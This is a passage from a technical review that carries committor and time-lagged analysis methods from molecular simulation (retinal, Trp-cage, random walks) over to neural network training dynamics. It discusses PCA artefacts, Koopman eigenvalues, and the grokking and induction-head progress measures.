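### Retinal: a committor reduced to four angles

Chemical reactions are harder because their barriers are usually much higher and their transitions much faster. In *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction*, Töpfer, Lazzeri and colleagues (2026) applied the shooting method to retinal, the molecule that absorbs light in the eye. They simulated a heat-driven reaction in which one half of the molecule rotates by 180° about a double bond. The simulation was in a vacuum, with the retinal attached to the amino acid lysine. The barrier was about 100 kJ/mol, or roughly 40 k_B T at the simulated temperature. With such a high barrier, q is almost a step function, so a network that learned only where q crosses 0.5 would be accurate for nearly every configuration but reveal little about the path.

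A dihedral angle measures the rotation about a bond, using one neighbouring atom from each end. Each end of this double bond has two neighbours, so there are four possible angles, θ₁ to θ₄. The team used θ₁ to define state A as angles within 20° of zero and state B as angles within 20° of 180°.

They generated 32,727 paths, of which 9.1% connected the two states. To cover more than the transition state, they spread the starting points about evenly over logits from −20 to +20. The first network received the 3,160 distances between pairs of atoms, which do not single out any part of the molecule. They checked it on more than 400 separate structures, with 200 two-way paths from each, and found it highly accurate for q between 0.02 and 0.98. In a histogram test on 145 structures with predicted q near 0.5, the estimates formed a bell-shaped peak with a mean of 0.506.

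Next, Töpfer and colleagues trained a second network on 381 bond lengths, bond angles and dihedral angles. They replaced each input in turn with random values and recorded how much the loss increased. Only the four dihedral angles about the reacting bond stood out.

The last step was symbolic regression, an evolutionary search for short formulas that fit the data. The best formula with two angles was

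$$g = -5.76\,(\cos\theta_1 + \cos\theta_2).$$

When both angles are 90°, g is zero and q is 0.5. When both are 80°, g is −2.0 and q is about 0.12, so a 10° change in both angles is enough to make the outcome fairly predictable. The best formula with all four angles was nonlinear. It multiplied a weighted sum of three cosines by the fourth cosine plus a constant.

The four-angle formula reduced the loss by only about 8%, but it was the only formula that reproduced the path of the simulated transitions. In those transitions, θ₁ turned first while θ₂ stayed almost still. Near the transition state θ₂ turned rapidly, and then θ₁ completed its turn, giving an S-shaped path on a plot of the two angles. The simpler formulas put the transition state in nearly the right place, but they implied that both angles turn together along a straight line. A histogram test at q = 0.5 would probably not expose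 this error, so a thorough test must also include other values of q.

The path of lowest free energy was straight too. Töpfer and colleagues attribute the S-shape to momentum. A transition took only 0.13 picoseconds on average, too little time for the rotating atoms to exchange energy with the rest of the molecule. The angle θ₁ involves four heavy atoms, whereas θ₂ involves a light hydrogen atom that can move faster. Their method is weak here because its committor depends only on positions. They suggest including velocities as the next step.

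### Learning from atoms alone

Somebody still has to choose which distances and angles to use. Contreras Arredondo, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *From Atoms to Dynamics*, avoided this choice by training a graph neural network, which treats atoms as connected points, directly on atomic coordinates. They then measured how sensitive the predicted q was to each atom. For a reaction that joins two small molecules into a ring, this analysis identified the four atoms that form the new bonds.

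For the folding of Trp-cage, a protein of 20 amino acids, the network received one carbon atom per amino acid, and these atoms differed less in importance than the atoms in the other systems. The folding rate calculated from the learned committor was 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ per picosecond, within the published range of 2.5 to 8.3 × 10⁻⁷. The calculated rate was about three times the reference value for alanine dipeptide and about four times the reference value for the ring-forming reaction.

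Chosen variables can still affect the procedure after they are removed from the network. For the smaller systems, the training data came from simulations that were pushed along such variables, and Contreras Arredondo and colleagues acknowledge that what the network learns depends partly on which variables were chosen.

### Choosing a training objective

Their network learned from a version of the variational principle that compares pairs of frames. A common form of this loss is

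$$\frac{1}{2\tau}\left\langle \left(q(x_{t+\tau}) - q(x_t)\right)^2 \right\rangle,$$

where τ is the lag time. It is convenient because a trajectory can contribute even if it never reaches A or B. However, Lorpaiboon, Weare and Dinner (2025), in *An exact multiple-time-step variational formulation for the committor and the transition rate*, prove that the true committor minimizes this loss only when the lag is a single time step. At longer lags, the molecule may enter A or B between the two frames and leave again, and the loss ignores the visit. Very short lags are not a solution, because a reduced description, such as a set of distances, then behaves as if it had memory. The team corrected the loss by taking account of any visit to A or B between the two frames.

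The difference was large on simulations of villin and Trp-cage. At a lag of 10 microseconds, the usual loss gave nearly the same committor to every configuration between the states, while the corrected loss remained accurate. For Trp-cage at this lag, the usual loss gave a transition rate of about 0.009 per microsecond, while the corrected loss gave 0.077, which matched a direct count of the transitions. Both losses were inaccurate at short lags. At 1 nanosecond, both wrongly gave an intermediate structure of Trp-cage a committor near zero.

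To judge accuracy, Lorpaiboon and colleagues grouped configurations by predicted q and compared each group's average prediction with what happened in the simulation. This check is useful for detecting bias but weaker than the histogram test. A group with a predicted q of 0.5 would show no error even if half its members had a true q of 0 and the other half 1.

In *Approximating committor functions*, Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre (2026) compared several objectives on the Müller–Brown potential. With equal amounts of data, minimizing the squared gradient worked slightly better than two losses based on pairs of frames. A new loss that uses every frame of a short trajectory did slightly better still, and comparing logarithms of q, which gives more weight to regions near A and B, improved it further. These results come from a two-dimensional problem. For each objective, the team reported only the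 best of 100 trained networks, so a typical run may give different results.

### End states, cost and rare regions

All of these methods need A and B to be defined in advance. The method of Kang and colleagues needs little else, since it can start from separate simulations of the two states. Jung and colleagues show how to extend the likelihood to any number of states. But neither method can find an end state that nobody has described, and such states are also an obstacle to defining a committor for training runs. The definitions also affect the committor's values. On a flat energy landscape, moving B twice as far from A halves the committor at every point that was originally between them.

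Long-lived traps are another difficulty, because the committor measures where a molecule is likely to end up but does not measure how long it will take to get there. A misfolded chain might have q = 0.3 and remain stuck for microseconds. A chemist can first use tICA to look for such traps, and then treat any they find as additional states.

Shooting also takes a lot of computation. The alanine dipeptide study by Mori and colleagues needed 200,000 trajectories for one very small molecule. Learning from two trajectories per configuration reduces the computation needed for training, but a careful check can still take more than the training. For retinal, the check used more than 80,000 paths, compared with 32,727 for training.

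However, guided shooting can reach events that ordinary simulation cannot. Jung and colleagues studied two protein helices that bind to each other in a membrane. The helices never separated in earlier simulations totalling about 3.6 milliseconds. The guided method produced nearly 4,000 separations in 20 days on a supercomputer.

Estimating a committor q takes many more trajectories when q is close to 0 or 1. Pigeon and colleagues show that for small q, the relative error of a shooting estimate from n trajectories is about 1/√(nq). Measuring a committor of 0.001 to within 10% therefore takes about 100,000 trajectories. Objectives that use logits or logarithms help a network use its existing data better, but they don't supply more data.

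Adaptive multilevel splitting produces more trajectories that reach B. It runs a batch of trajectories and replaces those that made the least progress towards B with new ones that branch off from the more successful. Pigeon and colleagues measure progress with the current estimate of the committor q and retrain the network on the results. Without such a method, predictions near the end states are difficult to verify. In one comparison for retinal, 175 of the 438 estimated committors were exactly zero because none of the trajectories from those structures had reached B.

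### From prediction to explanation

A trained network can predict where a molecule will go without showing why. Formulas such as those for retinal and the ion pair are the most readable way to explain the prediction, and they take little computation, but it is not easy to choose the right one. The retinal formula that described the path correctly scored only slightly better than one that did not, so a researcher who prefers the simplest formula with a good score could easily pick the wrong one.

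Rankings of the inputs need similar care. For alanine dipeptide, Mori and colleagues found that φ contributed most to the prediction near either stable state, but θ contributed most near the transition state. A single ranking for the whole transition would hide this change. Rankings also depend on which variables describe the molecule. When Kang and colleagues used distances instead of angles as inputs to their network, the two highest-ranked distances seemed largely unrelated to the known mechanism, but they encoded the position of one oxygen atom, which depends on φ and θ.

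An input can also be part of the mechanism and still have little predictive value. As retinal rotates, the atoms at the double bond bend out of the plane of their neighbours, first one way and then the other. Direct measures of this bending ranked low in Töpfer and colleagues' analysis because they are zero in the start state, the end state and the transition state. The bending was visible only in the relation between θ₁ and θ₂.

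## Where a training run breaks the assumptions of the molecular methods

Chemists designed these methods for molecules that cross back and forth between the same states under constant conditions. The villin simulation contained 68 crossings, so tICA could average over many of them. But a training run usually passes through each transition only once. The conditions also change, because most runs raise the learning rate at the start and lower it later.

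The averages that tICA uses depend on the length of the run when there is only one crossing. In a long enough simulation, the share of frames in the folded state settles at a fixed value, but in training, the share of checkpoints after a single transition depends on when the researcher stops the run. For example, a circuit might appear abruptly at step 500. The two-state formula used for villin, t ≈ 2p(1 − p)T/n, then gives a timescale of 500 steps if the run lasts 1,000 steps and 750 if it lasts 2,000, although the circuit formed the same way in both.

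The committor has a related problem, because a network that has begun to learn seldom returns to its untrained state. If every run eventually generalises, q is 1 everywhere. A usable version needs a deadline. It could be the probability of generalising by step 10,000, for example, which depends on the step count and the rest of the schedule as well as on the weights. Shooting still works, since it needs only a starting point and fresh randomness, but the variational method does not, because it averages over the configurations that a system visits in equilibrium.

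### Why steady drift ranks first

Consider a quantity that rises by the same amount at every checkpoint, such as a step counter. Its later value is always its present value plus a constant, so the two correlate perfectly at every lag. VAMP gives it a singular value of exactly 1, the highest possible. The symmetrised version of tICA subtracts one shared mean from both observations and gives slightly less. For a run of T checkpoints, with L = T − τ,

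$$\lambda = \frac{L^2 - 3\tau^2}{L^2 + 3\tau^2}.$$

With 1,000 checkpoints and a lag of 10, the counter's eigenvalue λ is 0.9994, which gives a timescale of about 16,300 checkpoints, or 16 times the length of the run. A circuit that switches on abruptly halfway through has an eigenvalue of 0.980 and a timescale of 490 checkpoints. At a lag of 100, the timescales are about 1,350 checkpoints for the counter and 400 for the circuit, so the counter ranks above the circuit at both lags. Repeating the calculation at several lags would at least raise suspicion, because the counter's timescale keeps falling without reaching a plateau.

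An analyst can include a step counter by accident, because many ordinary features behave like one. The weight norm and the distance from the starting weights can each rise or fall steadily for thousands of steps. A weighted sum of features can also rise steadily when none of the individual features does.

Dogra and Redman (2020), in *Optimizing Neural Networks via Koopman Operator Theory*, show how predictable such motion can be. They recorded the weights of a small network during training, fitted a linear rule that maps each step's weights to the next step's, and used the rule in place of the optimiser. The median ratio of the prediction error to the distance the weights actually moved was 0.0044. When they applied the rule, most of the weights were already moving in nearly straight lines. The rule also worked on a second network whose weights followed curved paths, so it does more than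 extend a line. Still, a method that rewards predictability will give a high score to weights that only keep moving in the same direction.

### Random walks that look like progress

Subtracting a straight line from each feature does not solve the problem, because pure noise also produces smooth curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a walk in which every step adds independent noise:

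$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t.$$

If the walk has far more dimensions than steps, the random steps are almost perpendicular. With steps of length 1, the inner product of the positions at times s and t is then about min(s, t), the number of steps they share. The variances and time courses that PCA produces depend only on these inner products, so they are the same for almost any kind of noise.

For a walk of n steps, after subtracting the average position, the k-th component follows cos(πkt/n) and has a variance proportional to 1/k². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the k-th component's share of the variance is

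$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

The first component accounts for 61% of the variance and the second for 15%. Some researchers measure displacement from the starting point instead of subtracting an average. The same inner products then give sine curves, and the kth component's share is 8/(π²(2k − 1)²), which is 81% for the first component and 9% for the second.

These curves are easy to mistake for signs of learning. The first cosine changes slowly at the start, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end, as it might if a circuit formed halfway through the run. The second moves away from its initial value and then returns to it, as it might if a structure formed and later disappeared. Plotted against each other, they trace a parabola, whose bend resembles a turning point between two stages of training.

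Hess had derived the same cosines for random diffusion in 2000, while studying protein simulations. GROMACS's *Covariance analysis*, a page in the manual of a widely used simulation package, describes a test based on this result. The cosine content of component i, whose value at time t is p_i(t), is

$$\frac{2}{T}\,\frac{\left(\int_0^T \cos(i\pi t/T)\,p_i(t)\,dt\right)^2}{\int_0^T p_i(t)^2\,dt}.$$

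A cosine content near 1 suggests random diffusion. According to a guide from the Max Planck Institute for Biophysical Chemistry, a high value means only that the simulation has not run long enough to converge, not that the direction is meaningless. The test is of limited use for training runs, because an abrupt step halfway through a run has a cosine content of 0.81 even with no diffusion.

The loss also pulls the weights towards a minimum, while a free random walk has no such pull. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein added one that removes a fraction α of the displacement at each step. A walk that starts at the minimum behaves like a free one for roughly 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, which is about 50 for α = 0.01 and 5,000 for α = 0.0001. It then wanders at a nearly constant distance from the minimum. If the pull is stronger in some directions than in others, the directions with the weakest pull come to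 dominate PCA. The weights can wander in those directions with little effect on the loss, so those directions are poor places to look for a mechanism.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then compared these results with real training. They trained ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, for 150,000 steps and recorded 1,500 consecutive steps at the beginning, middle and end. The variances resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift. The first component explained more of the variance than it would in a random walk without drift, especially late in training, and the others generally matched that walk. Over the whole run, the curves looked like those of a walk with shrinking steps. A falling learning rate can therefore change the curves even if nothing else about the training changes.

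### A first component of about 80%

In *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, Xu (2026) trained a transformer with 51 million weights using AdamW, a common optimiser, and saved a checkpoint every 200 steps for 10,000 steps. PCA of the displacement from the starting point, without centring, put between 77.9% and 81.2% of the variance in the first component for all eight blocks of the network and both seeds. Xu describes the trajectory as overwhelmingly one-dimensional, but a random walk would also put 81% of the variance in the first component.

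Xu also scaled every displacement to the same length before applying PCA. The first two components then accounted for about 71.5% and 12% of the variance, compared with 69% and 13% for a long random walk.

Further experiments varied β₂, which controls how long the size of past gradients affects the optimiser's steps. Without scaling, the first component's share stayed between 79% and 83% at all five settings, including one at which the weights moved more than 1,000 times as far and the network failed at the test task. With scaling, the share fell from 69% to 53% at that extreme setting. Xu takes this as evidence that the optimiser creates the dominant direction.

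Some of the other evidence also needs a different baseline. Early in training, the change in the weights over 200 steps had a cosine of 0.15 to 0.32 with the first component. Xu compares this with about 0.01 for unrelated directions. But PCA builds the component from those same changes, so even in a random walk of 50 steps, the earliest steps would have a cosine of about 0.2 with it.

The leading directions of the first 4,000 steps and the last 6,000 had a cosine of 0.32, an angle of 71°. Xu links this angle to a change in the training objective at step 4,000. In a random walk with 25 million dimensions, the two directions would be almost exactly perpendicular, so their similarity is hard to explain by a random walk.

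### Random walks under tICA

tICA uses the order of the frames, so it might seem better protected against noise. Schultze and Grubmüller (2021), in *Time-Lagged Independent Component Analysis of Random Walks and Protein Dynamics*, found that it also turns random walks into cosines at short lags. At longer lags, the results change abruptly. For walks of 1,000 steps in 50 dimensions, faster waves began to replace the second component at a lag of about 90 and the first at lags above 150. A wave whose period equals the lag repeats itself after exactly that time, so it scores well at that lag and may score badly at others.

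In long walks with many dimensions, the first of these changes seems to occur at a lag proportional to n/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. A small change in how the team estimated C(0) also replaced the cosines at short lags with sine waves of twice the frequency.

Schultze and Grubmüller compared these walks with one-microsecond simulations of two proteins. The results for a protein of 330 amino acids closely resembled those for a 40-dimensional random walk, including the abrupt changes. Both showed clusters of points that an analyst would normally interpret as metastable states, although a random walk has no such states. The results for a protein fragment of 34 amino acids formed three clusters and did not resemble a random walk, presumably because the simulation was long enough for the fragment to explore its states. In training, apparent clusters would look like stages of learning,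 and it would be hard to confirm that they are real from a single run, which rarely revisits a stage.

A more basic difficulty is that a training run can have far more features than frames. Schultze and Grubmüller show that if there are as many features as frames, the data drop out of the tICA equation. Weighted sums of that many features can reproduce practically any curve, so tICA returns the curves with the highest autocorrelation, whatever the trajectory contains. Xu's run has 51 frames (the checkpoints) and about 25 million features (the weights in the analysed matrices). Applied directly to those weights, tICA would give essentially the same curves for a network that learned the task as for one that learned nothing.

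### Interchangeable hidden units

Observing more transitions would require many training runs, rather than more checkpoints from the same run, but the weights of different runs do not correspond to one another. Every atom in a protein has a fixed place in the chain, so the distance between the third and eighth amino acids means the same thing in every simulation. The order of the hidden units in a network layer is arbitrary, because reordering them along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged.

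Two runs can learn the same function with their hidden units in a different order, and averaging their weights can then produce a network that computes something else. For example, a network with two hidden units can multiply its input x by a weight in each unit, replace negative results with zero, and add the two outputs. It computes the absolute value of x whether the input weights are 1 and −1 or −1 and 1. Averaging the two sets of weights gives 0 and 0, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. Covariances across runs have the same problem, since they also combine numbers that describe different parts of each network.

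A layer with only ten hidden units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Some architectures also allow continuous changes that leave the function intact, such as rotating together the query and key vectors that an attention head uses to compute attention weights. Chemists face a smaller version of the problem with water, whose molecules are interchangeable, so they usually describe the water around an ion without tracking which molecule is where.

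The simplest solution for networks is to compare their outputs. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) gave every checkpoint of every run the same 512 input sequences and recorded 16 predictions for each sequence. The resulting 8,192 numbers describe a checkpoint and mean the same thing in every run. Carroll and colleagues applied PCA to the runs together, but warned that PCA of time series needs careful interpretation. A drawback of using outputs as progress variables is that a mechanism can grow inside a network before it affects them much.

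### Memory outside the weights

Both tICA and the committor work best when the recorded state determines what can happen next. A checkpoint that contains only weights does not fully meet this condition, because most optimisers also keep a running average of past gradients, known as momentum. AdamW keeps a running average of squared gradients as well. Two networks with identical weights but different averages will take different next steps. Momentum resembles the velocity of a molecule, and the retinal study showed that ignoring velocities can matter when a transition is fast.

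How much this matters depends on the lag. A running average with coefficient β mostly reflects roughly the last 1/(1 − β) steps. In Xu's main runs this was 10 steps for momentum and 20 for the squared gradients. Checkpoints were 200 steps apart, so the averages at one checkpoint had almost no effect on those at the next. With a coefficient of 0.999, the average would cover about 1,000 steps and so span several checkpoints.

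The learning rate schedule matters at any lag. The same weights will evolve differently from step 1,000 than from step 9,000 if the learning rate has fallen in between. Adding the step count to the state solves this in principle, because the state then also determines the update rule. But the step count then becomes one of the features, and tICA will rank it first.

### Koopman analysis of training

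*Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics* (Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues, 2023) deals with some of these obstacles by comparing eigenvalues instead of weights. The method uses the Koopman operator, which takes any function of a system's state and gives the value of that function one step later. The operator is linear even if the system is not. Each step multiplies the value of an eigenfunction by a fixed number λ, its eigenvalue. The value decays slowly if λ is slightly below 1, oscillates if λ is complex, and grows if the magnitude of λ exceeds 1. For a molecule in equilibrium, tICA approximates the slowest eigenfunctions of the same operator.

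Reordering the hidden units leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. Two deterministic systems that settle towards a stable point have the same eigenvalues exactly when they are topologically conjugate, meaning that a continuous, invertible change of variables turns the trajectories of one into those of the other. Training with minibatches is random, so Redman and colleagues interpret their results as describing its average behaviour.

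To estimate the eigenvalues, they recorded the weights between the last hidden layer and the output. They joined the weights from several consecutive steps into one long vector and looked for the matrix that best turns each vector into the next. If the columns of Z are these vectors and the columns of Z′ are the same vectors one step later, the simplest estimate is

$$U = Z' Z^{+},$$

where Z⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Z. They used a refined version of this estimate and kept ten eigenvalues. To obtain enough data, they trained each network from ten almost identical starting points.

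Estimated eigenvalues never match exactly, so the team measured how far one set would have to move to coincide with the other. For a baseline, they paired similar eigenvalues from the two sets, swapped members of the pairs at random and measured the distance again. If few swaps produce a distance as large as the real one, the difference is probably genuine. The method passed a first check on two optimisation algorithms already known to be equivalent. In that comparison, 25% of the swaps produced a distance at least as large as the real one, compared with 0% when either algorithm was paired with an unrelated one.

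They then compared three kinds of neural network:

| Networks compared | Main finding | Swaps at least as far apart |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 5, 10 or 40 units, learning handwritten digits | Training with 10 units resembled training with 40; training with 5 did not | 81% for 10 against 40; 55% for 5 against 40 |
| LeNet and ResNet-20, two image classifiers | The first 100 steps were the most distinctive in both, and the dynamics settled after about 700 | 0% to 4% in the first four windows of 100 steps |
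| Transformers learning modular addition, with and without grokking | The eigenvalues already differed in the first 100 steps | None given |

The result for hidden layers is weaker than it looks, because neither comparison was significant in the swap test. The evidence for the image classifiers is stronger, but the two networks differed in their training images as well as their architecture, so the architecture may not be the only cause.

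The grokking result is the most relevant to early detection. Redman and colleagues trained 20 transformers normally, which led to grokking, and 20 with the overall size of their weights held constant, which prevented it. The two groups had almost the same loss on unseen examples during the first 100 steps. The networks with constrained weights had a pair of complex eigenvalues on the unit circle, meaning a steady oscillation, while the others had a pair outside it, meaning a growing one. The difference remained when the team used 200 steps of constrained training to make the training losses more similar. They suggest it may be possible to identify grokking before it happens.

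However, holding the weights at a constant size changes the update rule, so the eigenvalues could differ even if no circuit forms. A more convincing test would use a single training procedure that leads to grokking in some runs but not others.

Noise could also explain the oscillation. The team first reduced more than 65,000 weights to ten principal components. If the weights had followed a random walk, those components would have been cosines, and a cosine produces such a pair of complex eigenvalues on the unit circle. The swap test cannot rule this out because it compares two sets of eigenvalues only with each other, not with those of a random walk.

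### A proposed procedure

The following procedure is a proposal for a fairer time-lagged analysis of training and is not an established method. It averages over many runs at the same step instead of averaging over time.

1. Train a few hundred small networks on one task with the same procedure and different seeds. Save their weights and optimiser averages at the same steps, and keep the runs that fail to generalise.
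2. Choose a small set of features that ignore the order of hidden units. Suitable ones include outputs on fixed inputs, the similarity between a layer's responses to two inputs, and the singular values of the weight matrices. In modular addition, singular values also reduce the effect of different seeds using different frequencies.
3. At every step, subtract the average over all runs. For feature vector r in run i, this leaves

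$$\delta r_i(t) = r_i(t) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j(t).$$

4. Compute the VAMP matrices from the pairs δr_i(t) and δr_i(t + τ), averaging over runs with t held fixed. Repeat for several values of t and τ.
5. Fit the components on some of the runs and score them on others. Hold out whole runs, because neighbouring checkpoints of one run are nearly copies of each other.
6. Repeat the entire analysis on random walks in weight space. Start each walk from a real network's initial weights and match its step sizes to those of the real run, so that it follows the same schedule.

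VAMP is preferable to tICA here because training is not reversible, but it does not remove drift. The third step does this by subtracting the average across runs. A step counter has the same value in every run, so the subtraction leaves zero. A circuit's signal remains after the subtraction if the circuit forms at different times in different runs. For example, if 30% of the runs have acquired the circuit by step t and 50% by step t + τ, and none loses it, its presence at the two times has a correlation of 0.65.

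Differences between seeds that last for the whole run, such as a slightly larger initial weight norm, are another kind of slow variable that could still interfere, because their correlations would be close to 1. The variance across runs can help to distinguish them from transitions. It stays about constant for a lasting difference and keeps growing for a random walk. For a transition that every run eventually completes, it starts near zero, peaks when about half the runs have crossed, and falls again. A useful candidate should show this rise and fall on the held-out runs.

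The number of features has to stay well below the number of runs. With 200 runs, pure noise typically produces a leading correlation of about 0.3 for five features and about 0.6 for 20, which is nearly as high as the circuit's correlation in the example. Scoring on held-out runs removes most of this inflation, but a component fitted mostly to noise will still be a poor progress variable.

Subtracting the average removes the drift, but it also removes any circuit that forms at the same step in every run. This may be a problem for induction heads, since they formed within a narrow window of training in one set of language models. To study them this way, researchers would have to vary when they form, for example by changing the mixture of training data between runs, and then check that the variation had not changed the mechanism itself.

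## Progress measures built from a circuit that is already understood

Another way to deal with drift and noise is to first work out what the finished network computes. Researchers who understand a circuit can then measure how well each earlier checkpoint performs that computation. Steady drift is then much less likely to look like progress, and a single run can be enough. The drawback is that researchers have to reverse-engineer a network before they can measure anything.

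### The Fourier gap

A network learning a sparse parity has to find the k bits, out of n, whose product is the label. Barak and colleagues call the gradient bias that makes this possible a Fourier gap. For a set S of bits, let χ_S(x) be the product of the bits in S. The Fourier coefficient of a function f at S, written f̂(S), is the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all inputs. If S is the set of k relevant bits, f has a gap of γ at S when

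$$|\hat f(S^-)| \;\ge\; |\hat f(S^+)| + \gamma$$

for every set S⁻ that leaves out one bit of S and every set S⁺ that adds one bit to it.

The gap matters because these coefficients appear in the gradient. Take a single neuron that adds up its inputs with all weights equal to 1 and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the loss is minus the label times the output, the gradient for weight i is minus the average of

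$$\chi_S(x)\, x_i\, \mathbf{1}[\textstyle\sum_j x_j \ge 0].$$

If bit i is relevant, x_i occurs twice in this product and cancels, leaving k − 1 bits; otherwise the product contains k + 1 bits. With five bits, two of them relevant, the gradient has size 3/16 for the relevant weights and 1/16 for the others, with opposite signs. The first training step therefore raises the relevant weights and lowers the others, although the neuron cannot yet solve the task.

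For this neuron, the gap shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), so finding the relevant bits from the first gradient takes roughly n^(k−1) examples. Barak and colleagues also computed the gaps during training and found that they tended to increase, which their theory does not explain. For a simplified network learning parities of three or more bits, they proved that the error can stay above 49% for nearly all of the time before convergence. A researcher can compute the gap during that plateau only if they already know S, the set of relevant bits, which the network has not yet found.

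### How a small transformer adds modulo 113

Nanda and colleagues had to discover their circuit before they could track it. They trained a one-layer transformer to take two numbers, a and b, between 0 and 112 and output the remainder of a + b after division by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and trained for 40,000 epochs. The network soon fitted these pairs but generalised to the others only after about 10,000 epochs.

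The finished network treats addition as rotation. It represents each number by points on several circles, one for each of its key frequencies k. On the circle for frequency k, the number a sits at the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113. If α and β are the angles for a and b, the attention and hidden layers multiply the coordinates of the two numbers and combine the products according to the identities

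$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta,$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta.$$

The output layer gives each candidate answer c a score (its logit) that is approximately a weighted sum of the terms cos w_k(a + b − c). Every term is largest when c is the correct answer.

A single frequency would not clearly separate the correct answer from every wrong one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.990, so adding the two waves separates it clearly from the correct answer. The main network used five frequencies, and the sum of their waves has a clear peak only at the correct answer.

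Several checks support this account and show that the finished network depends on this circuit. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits, and 433 of the 512 hidden units responded mostly to a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues deleted all but these five frequencies from the logits, the loss fell by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the five waves, the loss rose to 5.27, above the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

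### Restricted and excluded loss

An earlier checkpoint may contain both a partial circuit and memorised answers. To separate them, Nanda and colleagues write the logits for each candidate answer as a table over all pairs (a, b). They then apply a Fourier transform, which expresses each table as a sum of 12,769 waves. Twenty of these waves belong to the circuit, four for each key frequency.

*Restricted loss* is the network's loss after deleting everything except these 20 waves and the constant term, and it falls as the circuit improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data after deleting only the key frequencies, and it measures how well the network can answer without the circuit. The method assumes that memorised answers are spread thinly over thousands of waves, so that deleting a few hardly affects them. Both measures therefore depend on the choice of the Fourier basis.

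A simplified example shows why the ordinary loss can hide the change. Suppose that all 112 wrong answers to one training question have the same logit and the correct answer's logit is higher by a margin m. The loss is then

$$\ln(1 + 112\,e^{-m}).$$

The Fourier transform splits the logits into parts that add up, so the circuit and the memorised answers each contribute to the margin.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
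|---|---|---|
| Margin from the circuit | 2 | 8 |
| Margin from memorisation | 6 | 1 |
| Full loss | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Restricted loss | 2.78 | 0.037 |
| Excluded loss | 0.245 | 3.74 |

The full loss is close to zero at both checkpoints. The restricted loss falls from 2.78 to 0.037 because the circuit can now produce the correct answer by itself, and the excluded loss rises from 0.245 to 3.74 because the memorised answer has almost gone. If the circuit had grown to 8 while memorisation stayed at 6, the excluded loss would have remained at 0.245. A rise in excluded loss therefore indicates that the network relies less on memorisation, and the restricted loss is needed to show that a circuit has replaced it.

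Memorisation can also keep the loss on unseen questions high when the circuit is good. Suppose the circuit gives the correct answer a logit margin of 8, but leftover memorisation raises one wrong answer's logit by 10. The full loss is then about 2.13, although the restricted loss is only 0.037. If the memorisation's contribution shrinks from 10 to 2, the full loss drops to about 0.04 even though the circuit has not improved.

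### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues used these measures to divide their main run into three phases. During memorisation, up to epoch 1,400, the training and excluded losses fell together while the restricted loss stayed high. The network was fitting its training data without using the frequencies it later relied on.

Circuit formation lasted until epoch 9,400. During this phase, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the training loss stayed flat. The network was gradually replacing memorised answers with the circuit, as in the table above.

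The loss on unseen pairs dropped suddenly during cleanup, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, while the excluded loss levelled off and the restricted loss kept falling. Nanda and colleagues attribute this phase to weight decay. The circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation requires, so once it works well, weight decay favours removing the memorised answers.

They also tracked the Gini coefficient, which measures how strongly the embedding and output weights concentrate on a few frequencies. This requires less knowledge of the circuit, because the researcher doesn't need to know which frequencies matter. But the coefficient increased slowly until cleanup and then rose sharply, so it gave a weaker early signal than the two losses.

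The Gini coefficient can also fail to detect a working solution. Two networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units, reached a loss below 10⁻⁸ on unseen pairs, yet the Gini coefficients for their embeddings were about 0.25. Most networks trained with weight decay had coefficients between 0.55 and 0.8.

### Tracking progress without predicting the jump

The two losses meet the specificity requirement well because they measure one computation and ignore most other changes in the weights. They also passed a control test in which the network, trained without weight decay or other regularisation, memorised its training data but did not generalise. Its excluded loss did not rise.

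Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with the same settings but different random seeds. All five finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times, so the end of memorisation could not be used to predict when a particular network would generalise. A falling restricted loss shows that a circuit is forming, but Nanda and colleagues know of no threshold at which the jump must follow.

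Later runs on the same task can partly avoid the need to analyse a finished network first. The researcher would already know what kind of circuit to expect, so could compute the version of excluded loss that tests all 56 frequencies while the network trains. A new task would require a new analysis, and Nanda and colleagues say theirs took considerable manual effort. Barez and colleagues add that no study has shown that quantitative findings from grokking carry over to language model pretraining, which uses far more data, different weight decay and fewer passes over each example.

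Deleting frequencies, like deleting an induction head, shows only what the network relies on at one checkpoint. To find out whether the circuit's growth caused the later jump, or whether one part of the circuit was delaying the others, researchers have to intervene during training.

### Clamping parts of an induction circuit

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) builds progress measures from a circuit that spans two layers. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, and an induction head in the second layer uses that information to find the position after an earlier occurrence of the current token.

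In one experiment, small transformers with only attention layers learned to label images of handwritten characters. Each input contained two characters, each followed by its label, and then one of the two characters again. The labels were random in every sequence, so the network had to find the matching character and copy its label. At first it learned only to choose between the two labels shown, which gave 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99%.

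The usual progress measure for this circuit is an induction head's attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. This measure rose when the loss dropped and did not explain why the plateau lasted so long.

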